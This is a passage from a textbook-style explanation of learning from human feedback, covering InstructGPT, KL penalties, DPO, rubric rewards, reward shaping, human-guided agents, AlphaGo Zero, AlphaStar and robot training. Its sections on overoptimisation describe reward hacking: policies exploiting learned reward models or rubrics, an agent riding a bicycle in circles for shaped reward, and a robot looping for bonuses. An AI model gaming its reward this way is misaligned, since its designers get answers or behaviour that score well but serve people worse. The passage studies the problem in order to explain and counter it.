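*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to language models that summarise posts from the website Reddit. OpenAI then extended it to instructions of all kinds. A language model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to do what users asked, in three stages:

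1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses, and the model cloned them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these.
3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, trained it to increase the reward model's score.

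Contractors preferred the responses of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred it 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. The first stage alone had already produced a clear improvement over GPT-3, so reinforcement learning was responsible for only part of the gain.

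The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. Ouyang and colleagues stress that the result reflects the preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not human values in general.

### Staying close to the starting model

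The third stage of InstructGPT has an extra term. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the first stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the new model's own responses. It is zero if the two models are identical, and grows as the new model favours responses that the old one would rarely have given.

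The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, with rewards 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the answer with reward 1 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time. The designer wants the smaller $\beta$ if the reward model ranks the two answers correctly, but if the ranking is wrong, the trained model will almost always give the worse answer.

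### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

A reward model is only an estimate of what people want. An agent that searches hard enough for high scores will find answers that the reward model overrates, and after some point further training makes the answers worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes these answers as typically repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated.

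Measuring the overoptimisation of a reward model directly would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's outputs against a proxy and tracked both scores. As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

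They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the penalty strength. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the best of 6 answers has a gold score of 0.75, the best of 150 has 1.0, and the best of 22,000 has 0.75 again. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-$n$ formula to results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at $n = 60{,}000$.

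Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. The proxy's scores contain random error, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. On its own, this error would slow the rise in quality but could not reverse it. The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

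Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but did not exploit the proxy more. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty helped only as much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their experiment also leaves out human raters' errors, because the gold model is right by definition.

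Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so at best they allow the agent to find the best of those. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way, to $\sqrt{2K}$. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

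$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

By this formula, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The formula also implies that the distance a designer lets the policy drift should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, the square root of $\ln M$ accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ itself fitted equally well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact curve.

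Designers can also average several reward models so that the policy can't exploit the errors of a single one, but averaging doesn't correct errors that all the models share. A more direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them, as in Christiano and colleagues' loop.

### After InstructGPT

Researchers have since simplified this process and reduced the role of human raters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

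$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss for the policy itself:

$$L = -\sum \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

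This method, DPO, trains on stored comparisons, so the model doesn't have to write anything during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO. It doesn't prevent over-optimisation, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, and that correcting for length does not fix the problem.

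Later comparisons have mostly favoured methods in which the model keeps writing new answers during training. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO works much better if the designer regularly collects new pairs from the updated model. *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, found that online reinforcement learning beat DPO by 23 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7 points for models with 14 billion.

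A language model can also make the comparisons, following written principles, which is called AI feedback. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 replaces comparisons with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. For a question about a painkiller, a rubric might give 3 points for the correct maximum dose and 1 point for saying when to see a doctor. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the total number of points is the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward, such as a check against a known answer, is a rubric with a single criterion.

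People still take part in some of these systems, but earlier in the process. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), human experts put their knowledge into rubrics with a language model's help. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) generates rubrics and small checking programs from the prompts alone, without human preference labels. But the judge has to be good enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters on the answers of a policy of the same size. The policy did no better with this judge than with an untrained one, and the researchers concluded that the judge must be more capable than the policy.

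Policies can also exploit rubrics, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to reduce. Its training runs switch off the KL penalty, which limits drift from a trusted model, and instead subtract up to 0.5 from the reward for very long answers. Practice varies, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still describes limiting this drift as a central defence.

### Is this learning from interaction?

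In RLHF, unlike in cloning, the model writes its own answers, and their scores determine how it changes. RLHF shares this feature with learning from interaction, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking of it as supervised learning with a different loss.

But very little happens in response to what the model writes. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's environment as a "bandit environment", in which the model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. A rater comparing two cake recipes can prefer the one that looks better, but nobody bakes either recipe to check. Raters usually predict how useful an answer would be before anyone has used it.

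The reward model also stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so the policy learns nothing new about what people prefer, however many answers it writes. Christiano and colleagues' Atari agent interacted more fully, because the game responded to every move and people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour. InstructGPT's designers could repeat the second and third stages with new comparisons, but most of their comparisons were between answers from models fine-tuned only to imitate demonstrations.

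### Why reinforcement helps without new information

If the reward model contains only what it learned from the comparisons, it is not obvious why training a policy against it should work better than training the policy on the comparisons directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

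In practice, online and offline training give different results. Swamy and colleagues used both to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same human comparisons, starting model and DPO loss. The offline version trained on the stored comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, even though it used no additional human data.

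Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the online version's advantage did not come simply from more data. Both versions used the same loss and penalty, so those could not explain the gap either.

The remaining explanation is that judging is often simpler than generating. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know which way to turn in every cell. A network can learn the judge's simpler rule from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then takes on the harder task of finding behaviour that satisfies the rule, which requires computation but no further human judgements. DPO has to learn the harder task directly from the comparisons. The scores it assigns to individual words work like action values, which depend on everything that may follow.

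Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. When summaries were only two words long, so that writing one was hardly harder than judging it, the online version's advantage shrank to at most about one percentage point. They also scored each summary by its overlap with a particular human-written one. A judge then has to know the reference text, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Here the online version gained nothing, although the models could still improve, since further offline training raised the score slightly.

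These tests cover one kind of task, with fairly small models and GPT-4o in place of human judges for most of the results. But the explanation fits other cases, such as the Atari agents that learned to bowl better than the people who trained them. If it is right, the advantage of reinforcement learning should disappear when there are enough comparisons to teach the policy directly, and it should be larger in long tasks that require planning.

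## Combining human teaching with the agent's own trial and error

TAMER agents learned Tetris quickly but soon stopped improving, while methods without a teacher started slowly and eventually played far better. To help an agent learn quickly and still reach the higher level of play, a designer can give it a reward for the task and add human help. Success depends on whether the help changes the order in which the agent tries things or what it is trying to achieve.

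### The bicycle that rode in circles

In reward shaping, a designer who knows roughly what progress looks like gives the agent extra reward for making it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An agent that steers at random will practically never get that far, so they added a reward for progress towards the goal, with no penalty for heading the other way. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

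Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to an agent travelling along a short road. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal.

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| With a bonus for progress | +2 | −1 | +1 |
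| With a bonus for progress and an equal charge for retreat | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the bonus alone, an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that collects the reward of 100. The penalty for moving back cancels this gain, so the loop again yields its original negative reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising the state is, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

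$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode of three steps:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once in the sum, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, whichever route the agent took. Every policy's return from $s_0$ therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The action values in a state shift by the same amount as the state's value, so the advantages don't change.

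The robot that kept taking its cup out of the cupboard shows the effect with discounting. Let the potential be 1 when the cup is in the cupboard and 0 when it is out, with a discount factor of 0.9. Putting the cup in earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Taking it out on the next step earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which discounting reduces to −0.9, so the loop earns a total of 0.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form will change the best policy in at least one environment, so this is the only form guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer doesn't know the environment.

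The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the five-cell corridor, cells 3 and 4 have true values of 0.9 and 1. With these as potentials, a step right from cell 3 earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while a step left, to a cell whose value is 0.81, earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent learns after one step that left is wrong, even if it has never reached the goal. A designer who knew the value function would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate also helps. In a grid world where moves go astray a fifth of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Learning was faster with a potential based on this estimate, and also with a potential half as large.

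For agents that learn action values, adding a potential is equivalent to starting the estimates at the potential instead of at zero. The designer's advice is a first guess that experience overwrites. A bad guess can slow learning a lot, but it can't change which policy is best.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that robotics engineers have nevertheless mostly used ordinary bonuses, and that most tests of the potential-based form have been on small problems. On a simulated humanoid robot, the potential-based form sped up learning only slightly. Its main benefit was that the designer did not have to tune the size of the bonuses so carefully.

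### Where to add a person's feedback

The extra guidance can come from a person's approval instead of a formula. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and task reward as poor in information but flawless. They tested eight ways of combining the two on Mountain Car. They took the feedback models $\hat H(s,a)$ of the best trainer and a typical one from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents, and used each model to help an ordinary temporal-difference learner over 500 attempts.

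The most successful methods nudged the agent towards actions the trainer would like and reduced that influence by 2% after each attempt, halving it about every 34 attempts. Most of the methods that beat the unaided learner after 500 attempts also beat it when it had 1,000 attempts. So the trainer's help did more than speed up learning, at least within that period.

One of the eight methods turned the feedback into a potential, rating each state by the most approval any action there could receive. It had the least influence of the eight. Knox and Stone infer that the trainers' signals showed which action was better in a given state, but not which states were better. We would expect this if feedback resembles an advantage. Under an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of zero in every state, so the potential would be the same everywhere.

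*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) took the four methods that had worked best and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the human model counts.

| Method | How the human model enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The agent learns from $R + \beta\hat H$ | Helped on Mountain Car; no significant effect on the pole |
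| Q augmentation | $Q + \beta\hat H$ replaces $Q$, both for choosing actions and for learning | Helped on both, but less than the two methods below |
| Action biasing | $Q + \beta\hat H$ replaces $Q$ only for choosing actions | Beat both TAMER alone and reward alone on both tasks |
| Control sharing | With probability $\beta$, the agent takes the action with the highest $\hat H$ | Beat both TAMER alone and reward alone on both tasks |

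Action biasing and control sharing also worked over a wider range of weights. Methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action and the less they interfered with what the agent learned from the result.

Suppose that in some state braking is worth 10 in task reward and accelerating is worth 12, but the person prefers braking, so the predicted feedback is +1 for braking and −1 for accelerating. With $\beta = 2$, action biasing scores braking at 12 and accelerating at 10, so the agent usually brakes. It still learns the value of each action it tries from the task reward alone, and once $\beta$ falls below 1, it accelerates. Under reward shaping, the agent would have learned that braking is worth 12 and accelerating 10, and it would have to unlearn this after the person's influence had faded.

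Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the agent was already learning from reward. The trainer's influence grew in situations similar to those where they had recently given feedback, and shrank elsewhere. Agents earned the most reward overall when the trainer helped from the start. However, agents that had first practised alone for 20 or 25 attempts made better use of the training than beginners in three of four comparisons, and equally good use in the fourth. These results are suggestive at best, because each condition had only three runs and the trainer was one of the researchers.

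### A demonstration before practice

A trainer can't comment on situations the agent never reaches, but a demonstration can show them to the agent. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, using a maze of 30 cells where the shortest route took 19 steps. Their TAMER agent planned ahead, but only along the paths it tried, so it had to reach the goal before it could learn the predictions that would lead it there. The researchers then showed the agent one run through the maze, from which it inferred a reward function, which the trainer then revised through feedback. With the demonstration, the agent needed significantly less feedback. The share of feedback that was negative also fell, from between 75% and 82% to between 61% and 72%, depending on the discount factor. One of the researchers did all the training.

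The idea is much older. Schaal (1997), in *Learning From Demonstration*, used demonstrations to set a reinforcement learner's starting policy, values or model of its surroundings. After watching a person for 30 seconds, a robot arm learned to balance a pole in a single trial. The robot used the demonstration mainly to learn how the pole moves, and that knowledge stays valid however the robot later acts.

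### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The game of Go provides the best-known test of whether a human start is worth having. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, known as AlphaGo Lee, learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero received only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play and trained it as follows:

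1. In each position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search looks ahead along 1,600 lines of play, guided by the network, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, the loss for one position is

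$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

where $z$ is the result (+1 or −1), $v$ is the network's forecast of it, $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for move $a$ and $p_a$ is the network's. The sum is the loss used in behavioural cloning, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. Unlike a human demonstrator, the search gets stronger each time the network does.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. A larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 after 40 days of training. Master used almost the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

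| Program | Human games in training | Processors during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 | 5,185 |

On this scale, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

The 100–0 result is weaker evidence about human data than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added about 600 more. Together these changes could account for most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute most of the improvement to the new algorithm, but the match can't show how much came from the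 algorithm and how much from the network.

In a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, mostly by amateurs, and the other learned by self-play for three days. On professional games that neither had trained on, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-taught one 49.0%. Yet when both played with the help of search, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. A network can become more accurate by predicting people's mistakes, but this doesn't help it win games.

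This shows that practice beats pure imitation at Go. It doesn't show that starting from human games is harmful, because the human-trained copy never practised. Master started from human games and then practised, and it became far stronger than the people who had played them. Master lost to AlphaGo Zero, perhaps partly because of its human start, but it also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board, and the two programs may have trained for different lengths of time.

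AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. It was slow to learn "ladders", long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons, and a teacher could have helped it learn them sooner.

### When random play leads nowhere

Go suits learning from scratch unusually well. Every game has a winner, even when both players are beginners, so even the first random games produce a reward that separates better play from worse. The rules also provide a perfect simulator, so the agent can play millions of games using only computing time.

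StarCraft II, a game in which players command armies in real time and see only part of the map, offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. An agent acting at random will almost never build a useful army, so it has little chance of discovering a good strategy. DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 human games, which alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against a league of other agents then took it above 99.8% of them in 2019. Throughout this second stage, a penalty kept its policy from moving too far from the one it had learned by imitation, and some of its training rewarded it for following openings that people had used. Agents that DeepMind trained without human data were far weaker.

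Learning to write mathematical proofs from scratch is harder still, because there is no equally weak opponent to beat. A proof is either valid or invalid, and random steps almost never produce a valid one. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated about a hundred million more by working with the proof checker, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Most of its practice problems also came indirectly from people, through a language model that translated ordinary mathematical writing into the checker's language. In 2024 AlphaProof reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

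Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as evidence that experience can take over from human data, and most of AlphaProof's data did come from its own experience. But AlphaProof is equally good evidence that the first thousandth of the data, which came from humans, can matter a great deal, because without it the program would have had few successes to learn from.

### Robots that practise with a person at hand

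In the physical world, failures use up time and money as well as computation. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad gives the example of an agent that steers protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where one mistake would melt the beam pipe. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, agreed that reinforcement learning agents belong in settings where they can make small mistakes and learn from them to avoid big ones.

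Demonstrations reduce the number of failures, but collecting them also takes a lot of effort. According to Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, engineers typically need hundreds of remote-control demonstrations to make a general robot model reliable at one new task. Bıyık proposes learning more from the moments when a person steps in. The timing of an intervention gives some indication of what was going wrong, and a watching person's decision not to intervene suggests that things are going well.

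HIL-SERL, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented in 2024, combines all of these:

1. People collect camera images of success and failure, and a network learns to tell them apart. Its verdict is the reward.
2. A person gives a few dozen demonstrations by remote control.
3. The robot practises, and the person takes over briefly when it gets stuck or is about to do something harmful.
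4. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts.

The tasks included plugging a memory card into a circuit board, assembling a car dashboard and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot, with a person nearby, and success rates reached close to 100%. On average, the robots succeeded about twice as often as with imitation learning and finished 1.8 times as fast. People steering a robot remotely hesitate and take detours. Imitation learning copies these delays, but trial and error removes them because a discounted reward is worth more the sooner it arrives.

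The corrections in HIL-SERL resemble DAgger's labels, since they show what to do in situations the robot got into. But the robot doesn't have to treat them as the right answer. If it finds a quicker way out, it will estimate a higher value for that.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied a similar mixture to a much larger model in November 2025. The model, π*0.6, first learned many household and factory tasks from demonstrations. It then practised particular tasks while people corrected some of its mistakes and marked each attempt as a success or failure. A value function learned to predict how far the robot was from finishing, which gave an estimate of each action's advantage. The model trained on both good and bad actions, each labelled by whether its advantage was positive, and in use it generated actions to match the positive label. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. On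 some of the hardest tasks, including espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Bıyık also describes a way to reuse demonstrations to provide rewards. A system called ReWiND learns from videos of completed tasks to estimate, from a written instruction and the video so far, what fraction of the task is done. It has few recordings of failure, so it creates more by playing part of a video backwards, which turns a hand reaching for a cup into a hand withdrawing from it. The estimate can then guide practice on a new task that nobody has demonstrated. The designer still has to avoid a problem like the one in the bicycle example, because a robot that receives the fraction itself as a reward at every step may do best to stop at 95% and wait. Rewarding only changes in the fraction avoids this.

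### What practice can outgrow

Master, AlphaStar, AlphaProof and the HIL-SERL robots all started from human examples and ended up better than those examples. In each case people narrowed the search, but the reward depended on success at the task rather than resemblance to people. An agent with such a reward can learn that its teachers were wrong, unlike a TAMER agent, which learns only from human approval, or a language model being trained against a fixed reward model. Silver and Sutton argue that when people rate actions before seeing the results, they usually put "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue.

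Human guidance that helps an agent search can also limit it if the guidance never fades, as with a KL penalty like InstructGPT's. Suppose people choose a brilliant move one millionth as often as the usual one, and it earns 1 more unit of reward. The trained agent will play it as often as the usual move only if the penalty's strength $\beta$ is about 0.07, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it will still play it less than a thousandth as often. A move with a probability of zero in the human data stays at zero however much reward it would earn. Knox and Stone's fading weight avoids this problem, but it also removes the protection a penalty gives when the reward is unreliable.

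Agents trained on human judgement can often outperform their teachers, as the bowling and backflip agents showed, but they are limited by how well people can tell a better result from a worse one. For example, if the images that define success for a HIL-SERL robot include a memory card that is only half plugged in, more practice will make the robot faster at plugging cards in halfway.

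## What a model learns by predicting human text

AlphaStar imitated people's games before it began to practise. Large language models begin by imitating people's writing. In pretraining, a network goes through a very large collection of text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, \theta)$$

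This is the behavioural cloning loss, where the situation is the preceding text and the action is the next token. If a story contains the words "the kettle began to boil", training on it makes "boil" more probable after "the kettle began to".

The trained model writes by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. Its later predictions are based on text that includes any mistakes it has made, so errors can compound, as they can for a driving agent trained by behavioral cloning.

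Predicting text is only partly like behavioral cloning. A network that clones a driver only has to predict the driver's actions, but a network trained on text also has to predict things the writer didn't choose. The number that follows "we heated the sample and its resistance fell by" depends on the sample. The output printed below a computer program depends on what the program does, and the reply to a letter depends on the person who answers it. The same loss therefore trains the network both to act like a writer and to predict the writer's environment.

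### Predicting and acting

A model that predicts an expert's actions well can still go wrong when it acts in the expert's place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The model learns from recordings that show the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

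As a spectator, the model predicts correctly that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each one half the time. But if it treats its own choice like the expert's, it will be certain of finding the prize, when the real chance is a half:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

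The "do" marks an intervention, an action that someone chose without the knowledge that normally informs it. When a model treats its own action as evidence about the world, it makes a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

The error can outweigh real evidence. In another of their examples, an expert plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates this expert doesn't know which arm is best. It might pull arm 3 several times and never win.

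| Pulls of arm 3 without a win | Probability that arm 3 is best, if the model counts its own pulls as evidence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Each loss on arm 3 should divide the odds that it is the best arm by three. But an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so a model that wrongly treats its own pull as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six, and each loss ends up doubling them.

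Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The self-deluding version ended up mostly pulling a wrong arm in two of its three runs, and in one of those it pulled the same arm 19 times and won five times. In the final five rounds of its three runs, the corrected version chose the best arm in 14 of 15 pulls.

They also imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When asked again, it goes back to saying cheeseburgers. Its first answer was a guess, but it is still in the conversation, where it looks like a statement by someone who had read the menu.

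Ortega and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual teaching, changes the training:

1. The agent predicts what the expert would do.
2. The agent draws its own action from this prediction, and that action goes into the history.
3. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done.
4. The loss compares the agent's prediction with the expert's answer.

The agent's own choices in the history have no connection with the hidden fact, so the network learns not to use them as clues, though it can still learn from their results. The procedure resembles DAgger, which helps less as the clone gets better at matching the expert. But it solves a different problem, self-delusion, which persists however much data the model has.

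Counterfactual teaching requires more than recordings, because recordings don't show what the expert would have done after a different choice. Ortega and colleagues left that as an open problem, and pretraining uses only recordings. The effect is small, however, when the observations reveal the hidden fact. For example, a chatbot that can read the menu has little reason to rely on its earlier guess.

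### Playing better than every player in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether an imitator can become better than the best of the people it imitates. They trained networks to predict the text of games from Lichess, a website with players of every level. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None of them received the rules, a picture of the board or any reward.

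The networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only when they nearly always played the move they considered most probable. The setting that controls this is the sampling temperature $\tau$. In its usual form, it changes the probability $p$ of each move to

$$p_\tau(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\tau}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the model draws moves with the probabilities it learned. As $\tau$ approaches 0, it always plays the most probable move.

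Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise plays one of four bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 60% of the time. That rises to 90% at temperature 0.5 and to nearly 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Lowering the temperature amounts to a majority vote, which favors the best move because the players' mistakes differ and no single mistake is as common.

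This also works when players have different strengths. If one plays openings perfectly and endgames at random, and another does the reverse, the most probable move is right in both openings and endgames.

Zhang and colleagues studied a setting where every expert contributes equally to the data in every situation. They proved that, without a change of temperature, an imitator in this setting can't beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores.

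In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature to almost zero raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of this came from a small share of positions, where the gain could exceed 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder.

Voting stops helping when most voters make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall into a trap, an imitator at temperature 1 falls into it 60% of the time, and an imitator at a temperature near zero almost always does. Voting also can't produce a good move that nobody plays.

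The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same comparison does not hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The stronger players' moves did vary less in common positions, although three groups of players are weak evidence for a general rule. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

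### Predictors and imitators

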